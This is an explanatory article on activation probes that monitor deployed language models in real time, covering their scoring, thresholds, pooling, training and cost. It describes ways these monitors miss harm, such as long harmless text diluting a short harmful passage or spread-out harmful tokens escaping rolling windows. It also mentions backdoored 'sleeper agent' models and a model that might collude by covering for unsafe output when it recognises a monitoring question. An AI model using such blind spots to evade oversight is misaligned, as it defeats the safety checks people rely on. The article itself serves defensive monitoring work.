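# Real-time internal monitors for deployed AI models: what they cost, how they are installed and tested, and what they can miss

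## What is a real-time internal monitor, and what does "plug-and-play" mean?

A real-time internal monitor is a detector that reads the numbers a language model computes as it runs and turns them into a continuously updated safety score. Developers use the score to catch harm in the middle of a response, for instance when a user asks for help with a cyberattack or when the model starts to give it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats monitoring in general more broadly, covering mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as well, and warns that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

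A common alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe this as common practice for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The second model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that checking every interaction this way could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. An internal monitor avoids most of that cost because it reads numbers the model already computes in order to answer. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on harm that stays implicit in a dialogue, makes this a strict rule for "same-pass" monitors, which may read whatever the model computes during ordinary generation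 but may not trigger an extra run through the model.

### What there is to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it, computes an adjustment and adds that adjustment to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and a token's numbers at a given layer are called its activations. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, uses 2,048 numbers per token, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 (Bakker and Louizos, 2026, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*). After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into probabilities for the next token.

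The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, but not from later ones. By the middle layers, the list for the last word of a sentence carries information about the whole sentence, so a monitor can often classify a prompt from that one list.

A model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt, many tokens at a time. In decode, it writes the reply one token per pass, feeding each new token back in before computing the next. Both phases produce activations, so a monitor can score the prompt before the reply begins and update the score at every new token.

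The commonest internal monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one token, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples without changing the model. Probes are much smaller than the models they monitor. The three scoring heads in the default version of AERIC have 387 trainable numbers in total. The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues built at the developer Reflection AI (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026), has about 350,000, while the model it monitors has about 501 billion.

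### One harmful request, from prompt to reply

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on live models. In one example, Khatri trained a linear toxicity probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 1,400 labelled online comments. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Khatri then sent the model the insult "Shut up, you are a worthless idiot." The probe scored it at 0.991 during prefill, above the cut-off of 0.5, and the library aborted the request. By then the model had produced only one of the 20 tokens allowed, a line break. A friendly prompt about a recipe scored 0.025 and went through.

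A text monitor could have caught the same insult just as early. The words are in plain view in the prompt, and nothing prevents a second model from reading them before the first one answers. It would, however, have to run its own layers over those words, where the probe needed one multiplication with numbers that already existed. Khatri argues that a text classifier cannot flag a generation before the problematic tokens appear. That holds for trouble that only surfaces in the reply. It doesn't hold here, so the example is evidence that a probe can stop a request quickly and cheaply, and no evidence that activations contain anything the text lacks. (Khatri is also clear that this probe is a demonstration of the library and no serious toxicity detector.)

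The two kinds of monitor differ more once the reply begins. A text monitor may wait for the complete answer, check it in chunks, or follow it token by token. The Streaming Content Monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) follows each token, running in parallel with the model, and ends the reply once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. Text monitors can therefore act before the reply is finished, but they need a second model to process every token they check, and they can use only the words. An internal monitor uses the computation that leads to the words. AERIC tries to take advantage of this by training one of its scoring heads to predict whether harmful content will begin within a short span of upcoming tokens.

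Text monitors work with any model, including one that the customer can reach only through a company's interface, whereas a probe needs access to the model's computation as it happens. Alfano and colleagues add that text monitors can be precise and can inspect a stretch of output or an instruction to a tool before the system releases it.

In a longer conversation, one verdict is not enough. Alfano and colleagues want the score to rise when a request turns harmful, fall if the model refuses or offers harmless help, and rise again if the model later gives in. They illustrate the first rise with 19 consecutive tokens of one harmful request. The score starts near zero, climbs, and triggers an alert at the first token above the cut-off. Scoring at every token also creates more chances for a mistake. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a single flag blocks all later content, so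 the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. Without the averaging, one stray high score could cut off a harmless answer.

The effect of a flag depends on how the operator attaches the monitor. An inline monitor runs as a step in generation and can stop the response before the next token. An asynchronous monitor receives copies of the activations through a queue and processes them separately. This doesn't delay the response, but the monitor may flag harmful text only after the user has read it.

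### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes a decision only when somebody picks a threshold, the value above which the system treats a case as harmful. Suppose a developer tries a monitor on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

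Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If it flags 50 out of 1,000, that rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Harmful requests are usually much rarer in real use than in a test set, so a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the same monitor catches 90 of them and raises nearly 50,000 false alarms. If each alarm ended a conversation, the product would be close to unusable.

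AUROC summarises a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Khatri's toxicity probes have similar AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.85 depending on the layer. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

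Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation within a conversation. They set the threshold on validation data so that the probe flags at most 5% of harmless traces, where a trace is a whole conversation. This is stricter than a 5% limit on harmless chunks, because a single false alarm anywhere in a conversation flags the whole trace. On new traffic, the probe may flag more than 5% of harmless traces.

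### From diagnostic tool to production

Probes began as a way to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition models to measure how easily each layer's output could be used to predict the correct label. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. From about 2023, as Khatri recounts, several groups trained probes on language models to detect whether a model internally represents a statement as true, and others looked for concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. In 2024 an Anthropic team used a single direction in the residual stream to detect "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour. *Activation Monitoring*, presented at NeurIPS that year, reported that simple probes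 were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors. Researchers then began adapting probes for live use. *Kelp* (2025), from Alibaba, used a model's internal representations to judge at each decoding step whether a response was drifting towards forbidden content, and by January 2026 Kramár and colleagues had reported that Google was using misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

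### Four claims in one phrase

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls its detector, SIREN, "plug-and-play" because it requires no change to the underlying model's weights or architecture. That is accurate, but a reader who sees the phrase in a product description could also reasonably expect that responses will barely slow down, that installation will take little engineering, and that the same monitor will work on a different model without retraining. These claims are independent, and the evidence for them differs.

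A monitor that only reads activations leaves the model's weights unchanged by design. This is the thermometer property that Alain and Bengio described, and anyone with the code can check it without a benchmark. But a monitor that can stop a response still changes what users receive, even though the weights stay the same.

Published measurements of the slowdown are encouraging. On 63 harmful prompts, AERIC increased the mean response time of an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for a separate 4-billion-parameter text monitor built for streaming. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives an overhead of less than 0.5%. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of throughput with 64 simultaneous users, but they ran the probe on an additional GPU, so they avoided some of the delay by using more hardware. These percentages do not all measure the same quantity,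 and they come from different models and machines. Khatri, working with GPT-2 on a laptop processor, could not distinguish the overhead from ordinary variation between runs and made no claims about GPUs.

Easy installation is the claim most likely to disappoint. Companies run models for many users at once through serving engines, which are built to produce text quickly. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes an IBM plug-in for the popular engine vLLM, states that the standard package gives no access to important internal states. An operator must therefore modify the engine or use somebody else's modification. Several now exist, including SingProbe's for vLLM and SGLang, so easy installation is much more plausible than it was a few years ago, but it still depends on the engine, the version and the model. Khatri's vLLM adapter, for example, supports only one minor version of the engine and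 is labelled "experimental".

A monitor trained on one model may not work on another. A probe with 2,048 weights cannot be multiplied with a list of 4,096 activations. Even when the lengths match, two models trained separately can encode the same information along different directions, so the weights that pick out harm in one may pick out nothing useful in the other. Most projects get around this by training again for each model. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN separately on each of four models, and SingProbe covers 29 models with a separately adapted probe for each. Both are plug-and-play in that they leave the monitored model's weights unchanged, but neither provides a single monitor that can be moved from model to model.

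Bakker and Louizos come closer with a method that describes each example by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples. This gives every model the same coordinates, so a probe trained on one model can be applied to another without new labels. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its original model, or 0.40 above chance, would therefore have about 0.84 on the new one. The method can also fail outright on a particular model, even where a probe trained on that model would work well. The main version uses activations from every layer, while many ordinary probes need only one, so a more portable monitor may well be harder to install and slower to run.

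## Which internal signals can be read, and how do they become a score?

Some internal signals can be read without a trained probe, including those in the last step of the computation. In that step, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The model is confident about how to continue if one token has nearly all the probability, and not confident if many tokens share it. A monitor can detect this lack of confidence with very little arithmetic.

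### Signals that need no training

Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the candidates:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39. At 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 it rises to 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. Perplexity depends only on the token the model picked. For a single token with probability $p$ it is $1/p$, so a probability of 0.05 gives a perplexity of 20. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is 2.89 for the first set of probabilities and 0.29 for the second, where the choice was close.

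All three require almost no extra computation, but they don't separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. A model asked for the capital of France may give similar probabilities to starting with "Paris" and starting with "The", even when both openings lead to the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. If four out of five answers amount to Paris and one to Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all five amount to Paris, it is zero, however different the wording. Generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them takes more. The added time makes the method hard to use in a monitor that has to keep up with a response.

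None of these numbers measures harm. A model capable of writing working malware can do so with low entropy at nearly every token. Uncertainty is a more natural signal for hallucination, where the model makes something up, so hallucination is a fair test of it.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. The researchers had open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked each of these entities as supported or unsupported. The researchers trained probes to score every token as the model wrote it, and used the highest score within an entity as that entity's score. They compared the untrained metrics with an ordinary linear probe and with a probe that added LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weights of the model's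 own layers.

| Method | Long answers, 70B model: AUROC | Long answers, 70B model: recall at 10% false positives | Trivia, 70B model: AUROC | Trivia, 8B model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

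On long answers, the probes outperform both entropy metrics by a wide margin. Semantic entropy's extra samples did not improve AUROC over token entropy, though they improved recall at the stricter threshold. Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy, which was designed for short questions, so the comparison slightly disadvantages it. On trivia questions with the smaller model, token entropy beat the linear probe, 0.94 to 0.92. So an untrained metric can be a strong baseline when a response contains one short fact. It is much weaker when facts are spread over several paragraphs, where many other things can make the next word uncertain.

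The LoRA probe scores higher than the linear probe, but its adapters change the model it is supposed to monitor. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities. On the 8B model, a fairly strong penalty left the outputs almost unchanged and still gave an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.85 for the linear probe. That is a good trade, although a linear probe has the advantage of not changing the outputs at all.

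The labels are noisy as well. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the entities they had not changed. The process works best when the error is a fabricated entity. Many factual errors instead state a false connection between two real entities, so there may be no single entity to mark.

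Obeso and colleagues tested the scores on a set of hard factual questions, interrupting the model and replacing its answer with "I don't know" when the probe's score exceeded a threshold. Without the probe, the 70B model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but thresholds low enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers conclude that the probes are not reliable enough for production.

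A logit margin can also serve as a harm detector if the model is asked about harm. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) showed passages to a version of GPT-4o, asked whether each one contained violence or harassment, and used the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" as the score. This method needs no labelled data, and they found it a reasonable baseline. However, it requires another run of the model over the passage, and avoiding that extra run is the main advantage of an internal monitor. Probes outperformed it once they had enough training examples.

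As a compromise between sampling and ordinary probing, Kossen and colleagues trained probes in 2024 to predict semantic entropy from activations, so that a single pass could replace many samples. According to Obeso and colleagues, these probes are competitive with the sampled version but less accurate.

### From activations to a logit

A trained probe can look for harm directly, because somebody has labelled examples of it. Before the sigmoid, the output of a linear probe, $s = w \cdot h + b$, is also a logit. Take a toy model with only three activations per token, and suppose that training has produced the weights $w = (1.5,\ 0.5,\ -2)$ and the constant $b = -1$. For a token with activations $h = (2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$, the score is

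$$s = (1.5)(2) + (0.5)(-1) + (-2)(0.5) - 1 = 0.5$$

The sigmoid turns this into $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, which flags the token at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Since the sigmoid always rises with $s$, a threshold of 0.9 on the probability is the same as a threshold of 2.20 on the logit, and a monitor in production can skip the sigmoid.

Training usually minimises binary cross-entropy, a penalty of $-\ln p$ on a harmful example and $-\ln(1-p)$ on a harmless one. If the token in the example is harmful, the penalty is 0.47. If it is harmless, the penalty is 0.97, because the probe rated it more likely harmful than harmless. Gradient descent then adds $\eta\,(y-p)\,h$ to the weights, where $y$ is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and $\eta$ is a small step size. With $y = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the weights become about $(1.58,\ 0.46,\ -1.98)$ and the constant about $-0.96$. This raises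 the token's score from 0.50 to 0.74. After many such steps, $w$ points roughly along the direction that separates harmful activations from harmless ones.

Developers also have to choose which layer to read, and they don't agree on which is best. Tillman and Mossing got the best results about 75% of the way through the model, Obeso and colleagues read at 95%, and Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 by joining the lists of activations end to end. This probe let through about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks, and every version with fewer layers let through more. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing a single layer by training a small probe at each of several layers, plus a final layer that weighs the probes' outputs. This combination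 matched or slightly beat their single-layer probes.

Many recent probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, often called an MLP, so they are not purely linear. The network reduces the number of values to score and lets the probe respond to combinations of activations. Alfano and colleagues, for example, reduce 5,120 activations per token to 64 features before scoring.

### Pooling the scores of many tokens

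A probe that runs at every token produces a series of logits, $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_t$. The operator has to choose how to pool them into one number to compare with a threshold.

The simplest approach is to use only the latest token. This can work because later tokens carry information from earlier ones, but the readings are unstable. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested it on seven reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The probes used activations during that reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. Last-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for averaging over tokens and 0.93 for taking maxima. They did worse than both alternatives in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Their score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

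Other tasks give a different ranking. EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a write-up of probing experiments, reports that averaging across tokens worked better than using only the last token on one family of datasets and worse on another. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging did substantially worse. They explain that, when detecting positive or negative sentiment in movie reviews, most of the signal has collected in the last token and the others mainly add noise. The right choice depends on where the evidence is in the text, and a developer should test this before choosing a formula.

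Live use also favors formulas that need a fixed amount of computation per token. If scoring token 10,000 meant going back over the previous 9,999, each token would take more computation to score as the conversation went on.

**Mean.** The average of all scores so far needs only the previous average and a count:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{s_t - m_{t-1}}{t}$$

For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average of the activations. This is not true of maxima.

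**Exponential moving average.** This keeps a single number and lets old scores fade:

$$e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, e_{t-1}$$

Kramár and colleagues credit this kind of probe to 2025 work by Anthropic and, like that work, use $\alpha = 0.5$, so each score counts half as much as the next one. They then take the highest value the average reaches, which requires storing one more number.

**Maximum of rolling means.** The monitor averages the last $k$ scores and keeps the highest average so far:

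$$r_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} s_j, \qquad \text{score} = \max_{t} r_t$$

Each update adds the newest score to a running sum and subtracts the oldest. The amount of computation per token is constant, but the monitor has to store the last $k$ scores.

**Attention with a fixed query.** Here the probe learns two lists of numbers, a query $q$ and a value $v$. The query determines how much each token counts, and the value determines what it contributes. With $y_j$ for the features of token $j$,

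$$a_t = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The monitor can update the score with little arithmetic, even though every new token changes the weights of all the others. The top and bottom of the fraction are both plain sums, so the monitor stores the two sums and adds one term to each. This works only because the query is the same for every token. In ordinary attention, the kind inside a language model, each token has its own query, which must be compared with all the earlier tokens. Alfano and colleagues tried a probe with ordinary attention and found that it came close to their best detector but needed far more arithmetic.

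**A small recurrent network.** The monitor keeps a short list of numbers, its state, and rewrites it at each token. Alfano and colleagues use a design called minGRU, which in its simplest form is

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z y_t), \qquad u_t = (1 - z_t)\odot u_{t-1} + z_t \odot (W_u y_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the state, $W_z$ and $W_u$ are tables of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A linear probe on $u_t$ gives the score. The formula is close to the exponential moving average. The difference is that $\alpha$ was fixed, while $z_t$ depends on the current token and differs for each entry of the state. In principle the network can therefore hold on to a harmful request through a hundred neutral tokens and let go of it quickly when the model refuses. In the tests by Alfano and colleagues it was better than fixed-query attention at locating the harmful part of a conversation.

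Fixed-query attention never drops older tokens, because their terms stay in the sums. *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, which Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI published in November 2026, offers a compromise. Alfano and colleagues list its design as an MLP followed by fixed-query attention with a decay, which would make older tokens count for less. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

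### How a long conversation hides a short harmful passage

Suppose a model writes 990 harmless tokens, each with a logit of −2, and then 10 harmful ones, each with a logit of +4. The mean of all 1,000 is

$$\frac{990 \times (-2) + 10 \times 4}{1000} = -1.94$$

which is barely different from −2. In probabilities, the monitor has moved from 0.119 to 0.126. The best 10-token rolling mean is +4, or 0.98. Both monitors had exactly the same scores to work with.

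A good pooling rule should also ignore a single stray score of +4 in harmless text. The next table covers both cases and gives the number of consecutive harmful tokens needed after the 990 harmless ones to push the pooled score above zero.

| Pooling rule | Highest score after 10 harmful tokens | Highest score after one stray token | Harmful tokens needed to pass zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.94 | −1.99 | 496 |
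| Highest single score | +4.00 | +4.00 | 1 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | +3.99 | +1.00 | 1 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | +1.91 | −1.40 | 4 |
| Rolling mean of 10 | +4.00 | −1.40 | 4 |

The last column matters most for an inline monitor. With the mean, the user would receive 495 harmful tokens before the alarm. At the start of a conversation, the same monitor would raise the alarm at the first harmful token, so its speed depends on how much harmless text came before. Chrabąszcz and colleagues observed this in practice and describe the running average as smooth but increasingly unresponsive. The moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$ has the opposite problem, because it gives recent tokens so much weight that one stray token is enough to trigger the alarm.

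A rolling mean over 10 tokens can miss harmful tokens that don't come in runs. If the 10 harmful tokens are spread evenly through the text, one in every hundred, no window contains more than one of them, and the score never rises above −1.4, the same maximum as with a single stray token.

Attention can escape dilution if it gives harmful tokens enough weight. In the example, each harmful token has to count about 50 times as much as a harmless one before the score passes zero. With 99,990 harmless tokens in place of 990, it has to count about 5,000 times as much. The probe learns its query on training conversations, and if those are short, there may never have been any pressure to learn such a large ratio. Kramár and colleagues report trouble in the other direction too, with attention probes raising too many alarms on long inputs. Their MultiMax probe drops the weighted average and adds up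 the highest value that each of several heads (separate copies of the value list $v$) finds anywhere in the text:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\,(v_i \cdot y_j)$$

Adding tokens can't lower the maximum score, but each extra token is another chance for a falsely high one. A combined probe takes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and then the maximum over windows.

A developer can use a second classifier to judge the whole series of scores, rather than reducing it to one number by a fixed rule. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did this with features such as the trend of the score, its volatility, and how long it stayed high. The gains were largest where the ordinary probe was weakest, averaging 21.7 percentage points of AUROC. In one case, a probe trained on one harmfulness dataset and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing. A classifier using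 the trajectory of that probe's scores reached 0.80. The second classifier added little or nothing where the ordinary probe already worked well.

### Training when the labels are coarse

Most of these monitors score single tokens, but labels for single tokens are rare because it is far easier to label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. This mismatch makes training harder.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* illustrates the problem with two exchanges that open with the same harmless text. Only one of them later turns harmful. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one case and harmless in the other. Because the activations are identical, a probe minimizes ordinary cross-entropy by outputting 0.5 throughout the harmless opening. In a live system, this would create a constant risk of false alarms at the start of conversations.

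Anthropic's fix has two parts. Logit smoothing replaces each logit with the average of the last 16, written $\bar z_t$. The softmax-weighted loss then makes the positions with the highest smoothed scores count the most:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from before, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. With a very large $\tau$, all positions count equally, and with a very small one, only the highest-scoring position counts. Anthropic used $\tau = 1$.

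If three positions have smoothed logits of −3, −3 and +2, their weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 under equal weighting, because the low scores at the first two positions add little to it. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.10, compared with 0.74 under equal weighting, so the weighting nearly triples the penalty for a confident false alarm. The larger penalty is deliberate, since a false alarm cuts off a harmless response. The weights depend on the logit itself rather than its absolute value because otherwise a probe would be penalized heavily for confidently and correctly scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

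Anthropic tested the two parts separately and together on recorded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The probe with neither part let the most attacks through, adding either one helped, and using both worked best. In deployment, *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of 16. The developers did not try training with the moving average, so the deployed probe uses a different smoothing rule from the one it was trained with.

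Obeso and colleagues faced a milder version of the labelling problem. Their labels cover entities, but in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. Their loss mixes two terms:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{\text{spans } S} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_S, \max_{i \in S} p_i\big)$$

The left-hand sum covers every token, with $c_i = 10$ inside a labelled span and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens belong to no entity. The right-hand sum uses only the highest-scoring token of each span, so one high score is enough for a fabricated entity, but every token of a real one must score low. Training starts with $\omega = 0$, which gives the probe feedback on every token, and gradually moves to $\omega = 1$, which lets it focus on the tokens where the error shows.

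The alternative is to use finer labels, which are more expensive. Alfano and colleagues had language models divide conversations into chunks and label each one. In matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating harm, while probes trained on whole-conversation labels were slightly better at the easier task of ranking whole conversations. A team that wants to interrupt a response at the right moment probably needs chunk labels, but a team that only wants to queue conversations for later review may not.

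### Prompts, sparse autoencoders and retrained layers

All of these probes take the activations as they come. A developer can also spend some computation to make the activations easier to read.

Prompted probing asks the model a question about a passage and reads the model's activations just before it would answer. Tillman and Mossing followed each passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token. They tried this on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of movie reviews. Prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes, most clearly when there were few training examples. They also held up relatively well when trained on English passages and tested on other languages. Giving the probe the model's own "Yes" or "No" as an extra input brought no real improvement over using either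 the probe or the answer alone, whichever was better.

The drawback of prompted probing is the extra pass, which also puts it outside AERIC's definition of a same-pass monitor. Putting the question after the passage reduces the extra computation, because the model can process the passage once and reuse the result instead of rereading it for every category of harm. With ten categories, a passage of 1,000 tokens and questions of 40 tokens each, the model processes about 1,400 tokens instead of 10,400. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question last was almost as accurate as putting it first. They also raise a more speculative worry, that a capable model might recognise the monitoring question and cover for unsafe output. A probe that adds no prompt cannot trigger this kind of collusion.

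A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained in advance to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for something recognisable. Tillman and Mossing used one with about 512,000 entries, of which 64 were active for any given token, and trained it on 136 billion tokens. For each entry, they took the highest value anywhere in the passage. They then kept the 1,000 entries whose averages differed most between harmful and harmless examples, and fitted a linear classifier to those. A live monitor could compute just these 1,000 entries and keep a running maximum for each, so the amount of computation per token would still be constant, but much higher than for a single linear probe.

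With plenty of training data, this did about as well as prompted probing and better than probing the raw activations. For harassment, as few as 10 entries were competitive. But the classifiers trained on English passages generalised poorly to other languages, and results from other studies are mixed. Bricken and colleagues found a small improvement over ordinary probes in a 2024 experiment on prompts about bioweapons, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Two later comparisons by other groups found little or no improvement in most settings. An autoencoder is worth trying if a team already has one, but training one just for monitoring would be hard to justify.

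Developers can also retrain part of the model as a detector. Anthropic fine-tuned a model's final layer this way and found that it outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, whereas linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the model's size. The retrained layer must run alongside the original one, so it takes more compute than a probe but far less than a second model.

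Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when there is spare compute while the model runs, autoencoders when there is spare compute beforehand, and a plain probe when there is none at either stage. They caution that, in their experience at OpenAI, a much smaller moderation model fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

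## What does an internal monitor cost to run?

To process one token, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations for each parameter it uses, multiplying the parameter by an input and adding the result to a sum. Beam, the Reflection AI model that the Iris Cyber Probe monitors, has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them (its "active" parameters) for each token, so processing one token takes about 46 billion operations.

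The probe's arithmetic is short enough to write out. It reduces 5,120 activations to 64 features, which takes 5,120 × 64 = 327,680 weights. Its recurrent network has two tables of 64 × 128 weights, or 16,384 in total, and the final linear step has 128. At two operations per weight, that gives

$$2 \times (327{,}680 + 16{,}384 + 128) = 688{,}384$$

operations per token, which is the count that Alfano and colleagues report. Divided by 46 billion, it comes to about 0.0015%. The count leaves out minor steps such as normalisation. The figure for Beam leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the conversation, so in a long conversation the probe's share is smaller still.

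About 95% of the probe's operations go into the first reduction. The total therefore depends mainly on how many activations the probe reads and how many features it makes from them, much more than on how it pools the scores. The simple MLP probe that Alfano and colleagues used as a baseline has no memory of earlier tokens, but it uses nearly twice as many operations because it keeps 128 features. Ordinary attention is the exception among pooling methods, averaging about 11 million operations per token in a 20,000-token conversation, 16 times as many as the recurrent design. This is still only 0.024% of Beam's own arithmetic.

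A text monitor has to process the tokens with its own parameters, so its overhead is roughly its size divided by the size of the model it monitors. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025) were two separately trained models, one for prompts and one for responses, which together added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model.

The overhead rises if the text monitor checks a conversation in chunks, reading each chunk along with everything before it. For a 20,000-token conversation split into 20 equal chunks, the monitor reads 210,000 tokens in all. A server can reuse most of the work on text it has already processed. Alfano and colleagues assume 85% reuse, which would leave 31,500 tokens to process from scratch. The table applies that assumption to the three text monitors in their study.

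| Monitor | Active parameters | Operations for the conversation | Share of Beam's own arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 350,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0015% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 billion | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 18 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 123% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 712% |

These figures slightly understate the cost of the text monitors, since they leave out the verdicts the monitors write and the work of comparing tokens with one another. But all three are general-purpose models, and an operator worried about cost would choose something smaller. A purpose-built classifier one-fiftieth the size of the main model would add about 2% to the bill if it read everything once. The probe is still far cheaper, but it would save only a couple of percent of the bill, so accuracy probably matters more than price in that case.

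### Reusing the model's own layers

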